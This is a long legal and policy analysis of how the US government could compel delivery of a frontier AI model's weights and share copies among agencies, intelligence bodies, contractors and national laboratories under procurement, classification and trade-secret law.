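Under a Commerce Department regulation, 15 CFR 700.13, a company must normally accept a priority order and may not charge more, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable ordinary order. It may refuse if it does not supply the item, if the buyer will not meet its regular terms, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has not sold it in the past two years. The last ground fits a developer that keeps its weights in-house and sells only access, though the government would answer that the company sells the model's output every day. The company ordinarily has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject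 the order, depending on the order's rating.

A company would argue that the regulation preserves its terms, because a rule against imposing different terms on the government makes sense only if the company's ordinary terms still apply. Commerce's rules on allocation orders similarly ban changing terms in response to an order. A ban on redistributing weights is among the most ordinary software terms, and more ordinary than Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

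The government would point out that Commerce can override these grounds for refusal. It could add that a company that has never licensed its weights has no regular terms for them. Its strongest authority is the allocation power, which the president may use "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defense requires. On this view, the president sets the terms, and the company's limit applies only if he adopts it.

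The company could reasonably reply that permission to copy Model M, unlike a condition on a delivery of aluminum, would enlarge the delivery itself. The president's power also covers the "extent" of an allocation, so the company could argue that an order for one copy allocates only one copy, and that any more would need another order.

That reply should work against an order that doesn't mention copying, but it is much weaker against one that expressly lets the receiving office make copies for any agency. A court that let the president's conditions override usage restrictions like Anthropic's would have little reason to treat a limit on copying differently. The company could still invoke the major questions doctrine, but that would be harder because the DPA is explicitly a statute for directing the economy.

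A use limit probably stays in force under a priority order until Commerce directs otherwise, but probably not under an allocation order that clearly overrides it. This is a weak outside limit because Commerce and the president are both part of the executive branch. It still has some value, because officials would have to override it openly in the order, which would give the company something to challenge.

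It may be harder for the government to apply the DPA to a model it already holds under a contract that limits its use, as it held Claude. The company has nothing left to deliver, so the government would be using the DPA only to remove a contract term. None of the Title I powers expressly covers rewriting a license after delivery. The government could try to get around this by placing a new order for the same file on new terms.

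### The "any lawful use" policy

Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum gave the Department 180 days, until around July, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The memorandum instructs Department officials, so a company gives up its restrictions only when it signs a contract containing the new language.

Read literally, "any lawful use" concerns what the Department does with a model, not who else may have a copy. DFARS clauses list the rights to use, reproduce, release and disclose software separately, so a license for any lawful use need not include a right to distribute. A developer could accept the phrase and still write that only a named office may hold the weights. The government would answer that giving a copy to another agency for a lawful mission is itself a lawful use, and the clause it proposed to Anthropic also covered contractors and subcontractors. A developer that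 relied on the literal reading without writing in such a limit would be taking a large risk.

The word "lawful" offers some protection, since a transfer that violates the Trade Secrets Act isn't lawful. But a company can consent to the disclosure of its own secrets, and the government would argue that the developer did so by signing a broad license. If a court agreed, a vague contract term would also deprive the developer of its main statutory protection.

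The policy could also weaken a company's position in a later DPA dispute. According to Rozenshtein, other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by late February, and xAI had done so for classified work. If the government later placed a priority order with one of these companies, it could cite the contract the company had already signed as proof of the company's regular terms. The policy also gives contracting officers a reason to reject a standard commercial license, because the DFARS lets them depart from a license that does not meet the Department's needs. A developer that wants to keep its limit on copying would do best to write it into every contract, including those that allow any lawful use.

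## Sharing between federal agencies and within the intelligence community

Once an office in the Defense Department has Model M, other agencies will have reasons to want it, several of them created by Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier models. The order puts the Treasury Secretary in charge of forming a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, helps with the clearinghouse. The order also makes prosecuting hackers who use AI a priority for the Attorney General, whose department includes the FBI.

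All three agencies could do this work through an interface that the receiving office runs. But if they held the weights themselves, they could run Model M on their own networks and retrain it without asking the office.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, the office needs legal authority to send the weights to the Treasury or the FBI, because both are clearly outside the Defense Department. The government has a better argument for sharing them with the NSA, which is part of the Department, since a secret that stays within one department has arguably not been disclosed. That argument would be stronger if the DPA order named the whole Department as recipient rather than a single office.

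### Controlled unclassified information

If nobody classifies Model M, the office would probably have to treat it as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that needs protection under a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy. President Obama created the CUI program through an executive order, the White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), to replace the markings that each agency had invented for itself. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, runs the program.

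Controlled unclassified information (CUI) includes information the government possesses as well as information it creates, according to Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* (2026). Weights delivered by a company therefore fit easily. The Trade Secrets Act provides the legal basis for protecting them, and the CUI program has a category for proprietary business information. The weights may also qualify as export-controlled technical data if export controls cover them. Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding And Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) lists such data among the common examples of CUI.

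CUI status does little to limit copying. The program's regulation, 32 CFR part 2002, lets an agency share CUI for any "lawful government purpose", as long as the underlying law permits it. The Treasury's clearinghouse and an FBI investigation would both qualify. The agency that designated the information can add a tighter marking, such as one that restricts it to federal employees or to a list of named recipients, and a list with only one recipient would closely resemble the use limit a developer wants.

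The Defense Department would choose the names on the list and could add more later. An agency head can also waive the program's requirements in urgent circumstances, under rules that ISOO revised in September 2026. A developer with any bargaining power should ask for the list marking in its contract, because otherwise it has no say over the marking.

### Statutes on cooperation between agencies

To satisfy the Trade Secrets Act, the government would look for a statute that lets agencies share information. The obvious candidate is section 3510 of title 44, part of the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits the paperwork that the government can demand from the public. As printed in FindLaw's *44 U.S.C. § 3510*, subsection (a) lets an agency share information gathered through a "collection of information" with other agencies, and lets the director of the Office of Management and Budget direct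 it to do so, as long as no other law prohibits the sharing.

Section 3510 authorizes disclosure unless another law forbids it, but the Trade Secrets Act forbids disclosure only when no law authorizes it, so it is unclear which one controls. A company could reasonably argue that Congress meant secrecy laws to override section 3510. The government could reasonably answer that the Trade Secrets Act covers nearly everything businesses report, so under the company's reading section 3510 would hardly ever let agencies share business data.

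A court probably wouldn't have to choose between them, because Model M did not come from a "collection of information". The definition, which the EEOC (the federal employment discrimination agency) reproduces on its website, centers on identical questions or reporting requirements for ten or more people or companies, so a DPA order for one company's weights doesn't fit. The Act also excludes information that agencies collect during intelligence activities or in administrative actions against specific entities, according to CustomsMobile's copy of section 3518, *Effect on existing laws and regulations*. The government would have a somewhat better case if it demanded weights from ten developers under one rule.

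Subsection (b) of section 3510 could help the company. Under it, when one agency releases information to another, the secrecy laws that bind the first agency's employees, including the penalties, also bind the second agency's employees. The subsection covers information "obtained by an agency" and does not mention a collection of information, so the company could argue that it applies to Model M. The government would reply that subsection (b) regulates only the sharing that subsection (a) permits.

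The disagreement has little practical effect, because the Trade Secrets Act already covers employees of the Treasury and the FBI. Subsection (b) would matter more if Congress wrote a secrecy duty that applied only to Defense Department staff. It carries over "provisions of law" to the receiving agency, which would not normally include a contract term allowing only one copy. It also doesn't limit the number of agencies that can receive the weights. The executive can't waive the secrecy duty, since only Congress can change the statute, but an agency can comply with it and still make another copy.

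The government could also rely on the Economy Act (31 U.S.C. 1535), which lets one agency buy goods or services from another. The Treasury could pay the Defense Department to supply Model M. But the head of the ordering agency must first decide that a commercial company could not provide the same thing as conveniently or cheaply. If the developer sells access to Model M, the Treasury would have to explain why buying that access was not good enough. It could answer that it needs the weights for a closed network, and a court would probably defer to that judgment. Even then, the developer could argue that a general power to trade goods and services does not authorize the disclosure of trade secrets.

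### Executive Order 14243

*Executive Order 14243* (2025) also requires agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to unclassified records, data and software systems. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticized the order for giving agencies unfettered access to records that hold sensitive personal information.

Model M is a file of data and the core of a software system, so it seems to fall within that list. But the access has to serve the administration's priorities on identifying and eliminating waste, fraud and abuse. The Treasury could say it wants Model M to look for fraudulent payments. The NSA's search for software flaws and the FBI's hacking cases have no obvious connection to that purpose.

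The order also does not require agencies to hand over a copy of a model's weights. It calls for access to software systems, which agencies can give through an interface. It calls for "sharing and consolidation" only of records, and weights are an odd sort of record because they do not document anything the agency did.

The order also cannot by itself authorize a disclosure under the Trade Secrets Act. Agencies must follow it only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", and it cites no particular statute that could grant the power *Chrysler* requires.

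The executive order could still make refusal harder because it overrides earlier executive orders, and some regulations, that block the sharing it describes. The Defense Department might therefore be unable to cite a CUI marking to refuse a request from a Treasury fraud team, although it could still cite the Trade Secrets Act. The president can extend the order to other purposes at any time. The order currently covers only unclassified material, so it would not apply to Model M if the model were classified.

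### Whether the government can classify a company's model

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the general rules for classified information. ISOO's director wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) that the order still defines them. Executive Order 14243 told agencies to review their classification policies, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation read that as a hint that a new classification order might follow. As of early December 2026, ISOO's notices on classified information showed no sign of a replacement.

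Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* reprints the order's conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision, the information must belong to a listed category, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that unauthorized disclosure could cause. Model M would meet these conditions without much trouble. The categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and a model that finds software vulnerabilities could clearly damage national security if an adversary obtained it.

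The disputed condition is that the information must be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or "under the control of the United States Government". The order doesn't define control, but the 1995 order it replaced defined control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information.

The better reading is that the Department controls the copy delivered to it, because it decides who can open that copy and can delete it at any time. A developer could argue that possessing a file is not control, especially if a contract limits what the Department may do with it. The government would reply that the order lists ownership separately, so control must mean something less than ownership.

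The Department could not classify the developer's own files, because it has no control over them. The same trillion weights could therefore be classified on a Pentagon server and an ordinary trade secret in the company's data center. The developer could keep selling access to Model M unless another law or a contract prohibited it. If the developer later published the weights, the Department would struggle to explain how disclosing its own copy could still cause damage.

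The order bars officials from classifying information to restrain competition, so they may not classify Model M to hurt its developer. But the developer can't enforce this rule, because the order creates no rights against the government. Someone with authorized access can challenge a classification and appeal to a panel. The ISOO (2026) notice on appeals describes the panel as a presidential body that helps the president use his own authority. Its members come from the executive branch, and the president can change its decisions.

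The Department could also run Model M on a classified network without classifying the weights. It signed agreements with eight companies in May 2026 to deploy AI on such networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Users' questions and the model's answers may be classified while the weights remain unclassified proprietary data. Taking the weights off the network would still require a security review to make sure nothing classified left with them.

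### Passing on a classified copy

Model M keeps its existing protections when it is classified. Executive Order 13526 leaves protections under other laws in place, so the Trade Secrets Act still applies. The order also adds several controls, and its implementing regulation, 32 CFR part 2001, adds one on reproduction.

| Control | What it requires | Who can lift or satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Need to know | The recipient must need the item to carry out an authorized government function | The executive branch official who decides whether the need exists |
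| Limits on reproduction | Staff may make only the copies that operations require | The agency that needs the copies, unless the originating agency has restricted copying |
| Originator control | The originating agency must approve each release to another agency | The originating agency; the president; an agency head in some emergencies |
| Special access program | Officials must keep the group with access reasonably small | The official who created the program; the president |

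A recipient also needs a security clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement. Thousands of employees at the NSA, the Treasury and the FBI already have both, so in practice the need-to-know requirement is the main limit on access.

Applying the need-to-know rule strictly would greatly limit the number of copies of Model M. An FBI analyst who wants help reading malicious code needs only the model's answers, which she can get through the Defense Department's interface. Only a team that has to retrain the model, or run it without a network connection, has a strong claim to the weights.

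But an official inside the executive branch makes that judgment, and the order also requires agency heads to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who qualify for it. An agency that says it needs its own copy for reliability will usually sound reasonable. The limit on reproduction has the same weakness, because the people running the operation decide "what operations require."

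Under the older practice, an agency that received a classified document needed the originating agency's consent to pass it on. Executive Order 13526 reversed that default for newer documents. Once the Treasury has a classified copy of Model M, it can send the copy to the FBI without asking the Defense Department, unless Defense has required prior approval and marked the copy accordingly. The Treasury could also send it to certain recipients outside the federal government, because the order's definition of a "U.S. entity" includes state and local governments and private operators of critical infrastructure. The people receiving it would still have to hold clearances and have a need to know.

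Originator control removes that freedom. If the Defense Department applied this marking to Model M, the Treasury would need the Department's permission before giving the FBI a copy. This is the closest thing in the classification system to a rule against onward sharing, but it protects the originating agency, which for the government's classified copy is the Defense Department, not the company that trained the model. The company cannot apply the marking or object when the Department waives it.

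The originator-control marking also has gaps. Under these rules, the Defense Department counts as one agency, except when the information concerns intelligence sources, methods or activities. An Army office could therefore pass Model M to the Navy or the NSA without triggering originator control. In an emergency that threatens life or the defense of the homeland, an agency head may disclose even a marked item to people who would not normally qualify, but must then promptly tell the originator. If the president moved the office that holds Model M to another department, along with its functions and records, the new department would become the originating agency.

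A special access program would limit copying more effectively. The Defense Secretary can create one after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules are not enough. The Secretary must keep the number of people with access reasonably small and review the program every year. A program for Model M could require a record of every copy and every person allowed to access it.

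Unlike the other controls, a Defense Department special access program involves Congress. Under 10 U.S.C. 119, the Department must normally notify the congressional defense committees and wait 30 days before starting one, and it must report on its programs each year. Committee members could question the Department about who has Model M or cut the program's funding, but they don't get to approve each recipient, and the developer would not see the reports.

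The Committee on National Security Systems can issue binding security directives to the operators of systems that handle classified information. President Trump reestablished the committee, with the NSA's director at its head, in a memorandum signed on June 12, 2026, according to Hernandez (2026), *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*. The committee could require every holder of frontier weights to log copies or block large outbound transfers. That would make unauthorized copying harder, but an agency with permission to receive Model M would only have to meet the same requirements.

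The president can remove most of these controls by declassifying the file. In July 2026, he said he had given Bill Pulte, then acting director of national intelligence, permission to "declassify whatever you want", according to Mediaite's *Trump Reveals He told Acting DNI Bill Pulte to ‘Declassify Whatever’*. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, DiMolfetta (2026) quoted a former official who warned that careless declassification could expose hacking tools and put foreign relationships at risk. The remark concerned government records, and nobody has suggested that it covered AI models, but it shows how informally a president may waive controls.

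Declassifying Model M would end the order's need-to-know and originator-control restrictions, but the weights would go back to being a company's trade secret rather than become public property. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that Congress has the final say in some declassification procedures. Those procedures let Congress release information over the executive's objection, but not stop one agency from sending a classified file to another.

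### Intelligence rules on information about Americans

The NSA and parts of the FBI and the Treasury belong to the intelligence community, which has its own rules on sharing. Section 2.3 of Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, lets intelligence agencies collect, keep and disseminate information about "United States persons" only if it fits a listed category, and only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. United States persons include companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls them.

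The developer of Model M is a United States person, so it could claim that its weights are information "concerning" it. The claim is weak because the order's restrictions on information about US persons were written out of fear that spy agencies would watch Americans. They fit a dossier on a company much better than a product the company made. The Defense Department's procedures for its intelligence units explicitly exclude a reference to a product by its maker's name, such as a Boeing 737, from the definition of information about US persons. Model M, delivered as a working tool, is much more like the airplane than a file on Boeing.

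A better argument rests on what the weights contain. Language models memorize some of their training text, which includes material about many Americans, so an intelligence agency that holds the weights may hold some personal information. But much of that information comes from public sources, and section 2.3 allows agencies to keep publicly available information.

Even if section 2.3 applied, it would not stop copies from spreading within the intelligence community. Except for signals intelligence, which has stricter rules, it lets one intelligence agency pass most kinds of information to another so that the recipient can decide whether the information is relevant and whether it may keep it. This process works for a report, which an analyst can read and delete, but an agency that received weights would have a complete working copy before making either decision.

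Intelligence Community Directive 501, which the director of national intelligence issued in 2009, promotes sharing more strongly. It requires agencies to treat the information they collect and the analysis they produce as national assets, with a "responsibility to provide" them to colleagues at other agencies. Agencies must make this material discoverable, so that an authorized officer at another agency can learn that it exists and ask for it. A senior official called a steward can refuse a request but must justify the refusal, and a dispute can go to the director.

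The directive doesn't fit Model M very well either. The Defense Department obtained the weights under a DPA order for use as a tool, so they are neither collected intelligence nor analysis. If the NSA treated them as collected information anyway, the FBI would have a strong basis for requesting them. Congress has also given the director of national intelligence authority to ensure the widest availability of "intelligence information" within the community. The government might cite that authority to satisfy the Trade Secrets Act, but it would have to persuade a court that a commercial model is intelligence information, which is a strained reading of the term.

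The Attorney General and the agencies can revise the procedures under Executive Order 12333, the director can revise the directive, and the president can change either. Neither the procedures nor the directive gives the company a veto.

### Copies that agencies retrain

An agency will often want to fine-tune its copy of a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of material so that it does a particular job better. If that material is classified, the fine-tuned copy may be subject to restrictions that the original did not have.

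Under Executive Order 13526, incorporating, paraphrasing or restating classified information, or generating it "in new form", is derivative classification. The person who does so must carry the original markings over to the new document. If there are several sources, the new document takes the longest classification period among them. Duplicating a classified file is not derivative classification, because the copy already has the original's status.

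Suppose the Army fine-tunes Model M on supply reports classified Secret, and calls the result M-1. The NSA then trains M-1 on Top Secret intelligence reports that it has marked for originator control, which produces M-2. Finally, the FBI trains M-2 on classified case files with a similar marking of its own, which produces M-3. If the weights count as a new form of the training material, they take on these restrictions:

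- M-1 is Secret. Another agency can receive it on the ordinary rules.
- M-2 is Top Secret, and the NSA must approve its release to another agency. Because the NSA's reports concern intelligence sources or methods, the Army can't assume that it may have M-2 just because both belong to the Defense Department.
- M-3 is Top Secret, and both the NSA and the FBI must approve each new recipient.

Whether weights are a new form of the training material depends on the case. If M-2 can reproduce passages from the NSA's reports, its weights clearly are. If training on the reports only made it better at translating a dialect, the weights may reveal nothing secret. But nobody can inspect a trillion numbers and certify that no report is recoverable from them, so a cautious official would treat the whole file as classified at the highest level of any material used in training. She also couldn't mark the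 secret portions and release the rest, as she could with a document, because training changes numbers throughout the file. Any more specific rule would probably come from ISOO, which in March 2026 issued a notice on using classified and controlled information with AI.

Unclassified training material can cause the same problem. The order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that meets the standards for classification and that no single item reveals. A model trained on ten thousand unclassified maintenance logs might reveal which aircraft are unfit to fly.

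These restrictions limit copying more than any that apply to Model M itself, because several agencies that supplied the secrets may each have a veto. Each agency can waive its own veto, and the president can override them all. Although the developer's weights make up most of M-3, the developer probably can't see M-3 or find out who has it.

The restrictions also don't apply to the original, so the Defense Department can keep an untouched copy of Model M and share that one. Engineers can avoid creating a restricted copy by leaving the weights unchanged and supplying classified documents only when a user asks a question. Or they can store the results of fine-tuning in a small separate file, called an adapter, which the computer combines with the original weights when it runs the model. The adapter would carry the NSA's markings, and Model M would remain as shareable as before.

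An agency could spread some of Model M's abilities without sharing its weights. It could collect the model's answers to many questions and train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. The smaller model would not contain the developer's weights, so the developer would find it harder to argue that sharing it disclosed them. A contract could forbid distillation, but the classification rules would restrict the new model only if it contained classified information.

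Congress wrote the main rules for nuclear secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, even if no one classifies it. If an agency fine-tuned Model M on weapons designs, anyone who received the new copy would generally need a clearance that meets the Act's requirements. The president could not remove that requirement by amending Executive Order 13526, which does not override the Act. The Act gives the Energy Department primary authority to declassify Restricted Data. The Energy Department shares that decision with the Defense Department when the information mostly concerns military use, and the president settles disagreements between them.

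## Contractor staff and the national laboratories

Even when the government has formal custody of a model's weights, the people who handle the files and can copy them often work for contractors. Private firms operate many of the Defense Department's computer systems, rent it cloud servers and employ many of its analysts. Contractors also run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories.

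Claude's military deployment already relies on contractors. According to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, the US military's targeting system during the war with Iran that began in February 2026 was Maven, which Palantir runs and which used Claude as its language model. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic engineers helped on site and could monitor users' queries. That is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see what users type, unless the engineers monitored the queries from inside the Department's systems.

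These companies don't all have the same power over the weights. An analyst who types questions into Model M has access to the model but not custody of its weights, whereas an administrator who maintains the server can usually read the weight file and copy it. A cloud host can normally do the same.

### Clearing a company and its staff

If the Department classifies Model M, or runs it on a classified network, contractor staff need clearances before they can work with it. The rules are in 32 CFR part 117, which the Defense Department created by turning its industrial security manual into a regulation. According to the Federal Register (2020), the regulation covers licensees and grantees as well as ordinary contractors.

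The company needs a facility clearance first. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor the company, which cannot apply for itself. A firm hosting Model M could therefore sponsor its own subcontractor. The responsible security agency then decides. The company must exist under US law, have a record of integrity and be free of serious foreign control, and its senior manager and main security officials must hold clearances themselves. The criteria do not cover whether the company competes with the firm whose secrets it will see.

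A facility clearance does not include permission to store classified files, because the agency separately judges whether a company can safeguard them. A company needs only the clearance if its analysts use Model M at Pentagon terminals, but it also needs approved storage if it keeps the weights in its own building.

Next, the employee needs a personal clearance at the right level and a need to know. Some material carries further requirements, such as US citizenship for employees who handle classified cryptographic information (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The government grants the clearances, but the company makes many of the daily decisions about need to know. Part 117 lets a contractor disclose classified information to its cleared employees and to cleared subcontractors when the work requires it. A manager at the hosting firm could therefore decide which engineers can access the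 weights of Model M without asking the Department about each one.

In the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 117 defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". An administrator who copies Model M's trillion weights without opening the file learns nothing from them. But he could load the copy and question the model, so a cautious security officer would count him as having access.

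Employees also sign a standard nondisclosure agreement, the SF 312, before they see anything classified. The company must report anyone who refuses, according to *NISPOM in 2026*, a guide for cleared employers. The agreement is with the government, so the developer of Model M cannot enforce it. It also concerns classified information, so it would do little to protect the developer if the president declassified the file.

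When a contract ends, the agency tells the contractor whether to return or dispose of classified material. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency can also give the contractor written permission to keep some of it, subject to any limits the agency sets. A contractor that loses its clearance must return all classified material or dispose of it as instructed. These rules work well for paper, but returning weights achieves nothing unless the contractor also deletes its own files and backups, and the agency would largely have to take its word for that.

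Official figures for how many contractor staff hold clearances are old. The latest public government-wide report appears to be the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which distinguishes people who are eligible for access from those who currently have it. *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop, Backlogs Remain*, from the watchdog group POGO, cites an ODNI count of slightly more than 4 million cleared employees and contractors combined in fiscal 2016, down from 5.1 million in 2013. Judicial Watch's *Top Secret Government Bigger Than Ever* cites an official count from the early 2010s that counts contractors separately and lists 483,263 with Top Secret clearances, about a third of everyone cleared at that level.

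Newer figures might not be much better, because *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, found significant reliability problems in the data that agencies submit. Still, it is clear enough that hundreds of thousands of people outside the government have passed the checks, so the main limit on their access is need to know, as it is for federal staff.

### Nondisclosure rules for another company's software

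Rules separate from the clearance system protect the developer's secrets, whether or not Model M is classified. When the Defense Department gives a contractor software that carries another company's restrictions, it relies on a standard clause, DFARS's *Limitations on the Use or Disclosure of Government-Furnished Information* (2025). Under that clause, the software's marking determines what the contractor may do with it.

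| Marking on the weights | What the contractor may do with them | Whom the contractor may give them to |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted rights | Use them only to perform its contract | No unauthorized person, unless the developer agrees in writing |
| Government-purpose rights | Use them for government purposes, but not commercially | Subcontractors and suppliers, current or prospective, that need them for the contract and sign a nondisclosure agreement |
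| Specially negotiated license | Whatever the license allows | Whomever the license allows, after they sign a nondisclosure agreement |

The clause also has a paragraph on commercial markings, but it covers only technical data, which excludes software. If Model M's weights count as commercial software, that paragraph would not limit the contractor to using them for its contract, and the developer would have to rely on the terms of its own license. A specially negotiated license, clearly marked on the files, would be safer because the clause expressly requires the contractor to follow it.

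These protections depend on the developer putting a legend on the files and delivery papers. A developer that delivered Model M under a DPA order without that legend would give up much of its protection against the Department's contractors.

The clause gives the developer a right to sue, which the Trade Secrets Act does not. That Act also probably does not reach ordinary contractors. Under the clause, the contractor agrees that the company named in the legend is a third-party beneficiary, meaning that the company can enforce a contract it did not sign. The company can sue the contractor, and anyone to whom the contractor passed the weights, for unauthorized duplication, release or disclosure. The contractor must also cover the government's costs if the contractor's misuse leads to a claim against the government.

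The developer's separate right against contractors is a real limit on copying from outside the executive branch. It also counts against the argument's second premise, that the government can treat contractors as part of itself, because the developer would not need this right if contractors were simply part of the government. But the right covers only unauthorized copying. A contractor that copied Model M to a second site on the Department's instructions would have a good defense if the Department's license allowed it. The right is more useful against a contractor that makes copies for its own purposes.

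Some contractors advise the government on managing a program instead of building anything for it. They used to have trouble seeing other companies' restricted software at all. Foster Garvey's *DoD Adopts Final Rules* explains that the Department found this cumbersome, because a firm hired to oversee a program could not look at what another contractor had delivered unless one of two statutory exceptions applied. The Department changed its rules to let these "covered Government support contractors" in, on conditions:

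- The contractor may use the software only to give the government independent advice on that program, and may not use it to compete for any contract.
- It must make sure that the software's owner learns of the access within 30 days.
- It must sign a nondisclosure agreement directly with the owner if the owner asks for one.

Notice within 30 days is far too slow to prevent a copy that takes 13 minutes, but it would tell the developer who has seen Model M, which the developer might never otherwise find out. The developer should then ask for the nondisclosure agreement and keep it safe, because the Department may not have a copy. According to the Federal Register (2013), the Department dropped a rule that required support contractors to hand over these agreements on request, because it decided that collecting them was not worth the paperwork.

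A developer can also write its own warning. Boeing marked technical data with a notice saying that non-government recipients could use it only as Boeing or the government permitted in writing. A military contracts board rejected the notice because it was not one of the approved legends. Pillsbury explains that an appeals court reversed that ruling, finding that the standard clause does not forbid markings that restrict third parties as long as they leave the government's rights intact. The case concerned technical data, but a developer could argue for the same result with weights. A contractor who saw such a notice could not assume that the file was free to use, though the government could still give permission, as Boeing's wording allowed.

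The executive branch wrote most of these protections, and its procurement overhaul already covers them. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, contracting officers have used a new version of the Department's rules on software rights since February 1, 2026. The new version renumbers the nondisclosure clause as 252.227-7994 and keeps the restrictions on support contractors, but an official put the whole text into effect with a two-page memorandum.

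### A contractor that competes with the developer

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell the Defense Department classified cloud services, and all three also develop AI models. If one of them hosted the Department's copy of Model M, that company's administrators could read the weights, a direct rival's most valuable file.

Anthropic already relies on competitors to run its models, since it sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds. But Anthropic chose those hosts and negotiated the terms. After a compelled transfer, the Department would choose the host, and the developer might not know which company it was.

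A firm cannot qualify as a support contractor if it is affiliated with a direct competitor of the program's prime contractor or of a first-tier subcontractor (one the prime contractor hires directly). If the developer of Model M is the prime contractor, its rivals therefore cannot serve as support contractors. But if an integrator holds the prime contract and hires a cloud company, which in turn licenses Model M, the developer is a second-tier subcontractor and this rule does not exclude its rivals.

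A cloud host is not a support contractor, because it supplies a service instead of impartial advice. Under restricted rights, the Department may give software to a service contractor to fix defects, combine the software with other programs or respond to an urgent tactical situation. It must notify the developer, but nothing in the definition excludes a competitor. The Department must also forbid these recipients from reverse engineering the software for other purposes. That ban suited older programs better, because a rival might try to recover their source code. The developer could argue that distilling Model M is a form of reverse engineering, but there is no settled rule to that effect.

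Government-purpose rights are worse for the developer, because "government purpose" includes competitive procurement. If the Department wanted bids for a successor to Model M, it could give the weights to every cleared rival that planned to bid. The rivals could not use the weights in commercial products, and they would have to protect the file. But their engineers would learn how Model M's layers fit together, how its developer stored the numbers and how the model behaves without its commercial safeguards. If a rival's next product improved, the developer would struggle to prove that access to the weights was the reason.

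A contractor that misused the weights would face a lawsuit from the developer and could lose government business. A large cloud company has more to lose than it could gain from one stolen model, especially since models become outdated quickly. For a smaller AI company trying to catch up, the gain might outweigh the risk. A developer with any say in the terms should ask for a list of excluded companies, since the standard clause does not ban competitors in general.

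### Research centers and contractor-run laboratories

The contractors that run federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) work more closely with the government than a cloud company does. An FFRDC does long-term research that an agency's own staff or ordinary contractors could not do as effectively. A university, nonprofit or industrial firm operates it for the sponsoring agency. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is an FFRDC, and so are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons.

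The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* gives a center access to government and supplier data, including proprietary data, "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship". In return, the center must act in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor. The government's 2025 rewrite moved these rules to their own subpart of the regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025).

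If the Defense Department wanted Lincoln Laboratory to study Model M, it would cite this special access. The developer could answer that the passage describes a working relationship and does not create rights in other companies' software. That seems right. A center may need to see supplier data to do its job, but the Department cannot give it more than the developer's license allows. But if the license is broad or unclear, the policy would make handing over the weights look routine.

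The regulation also says that the government does not intend a center to use its privileged information to compete with the private sector. This statement of policy would be hard for a developer to enforce, but the risk of competition is smaller than with a cloud company because these centers don't sell AI models.

Under the Economy Act or similar laws, a center may work for agencies other than its sponsor when the private sector cannot do the work. The NSA could therefore ask Los Alamos to run Model M for it. More agencies would gain access to the model without needing their own copies.

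Under restricted rights, the Defense Department could send its copy of Model M to the Energy Department for use at Los Alamos, but the laboratory's operator would have to sign a separate use and nondisclosure agreement. The laboratory's contract is with the Energy Department, so it would not normally contain the Defense Department's nondisclosure clause. Officials could easily overlook the separate agreement, and without it the developer would lose its clearest right to sue the operator.

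### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The best-documented delivery of a frontier model's weights to a contractor-run laboratory was a voluntary one, to Los Alamos in 2025. On January 30, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models, the o-series, on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it.

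OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says that Microsoft would work with OpenAI on the deployment. For the laboratories' nuclear security work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. The companies and the laboratory have not published the agreement, so it is unclear whether OpenAI can veto a use or only comment on it.

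Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that OpenAI's people arrived at the laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of o3, one of the company's reasoning models. Joshua Keating wrote the article after visiting the laboratory in January 2026. Neither OpenAI's January announcement nor the laboratory's press releases mention the briefcases, but the detail is plausible because carrying a drive by hand avoids sending the file over a network.

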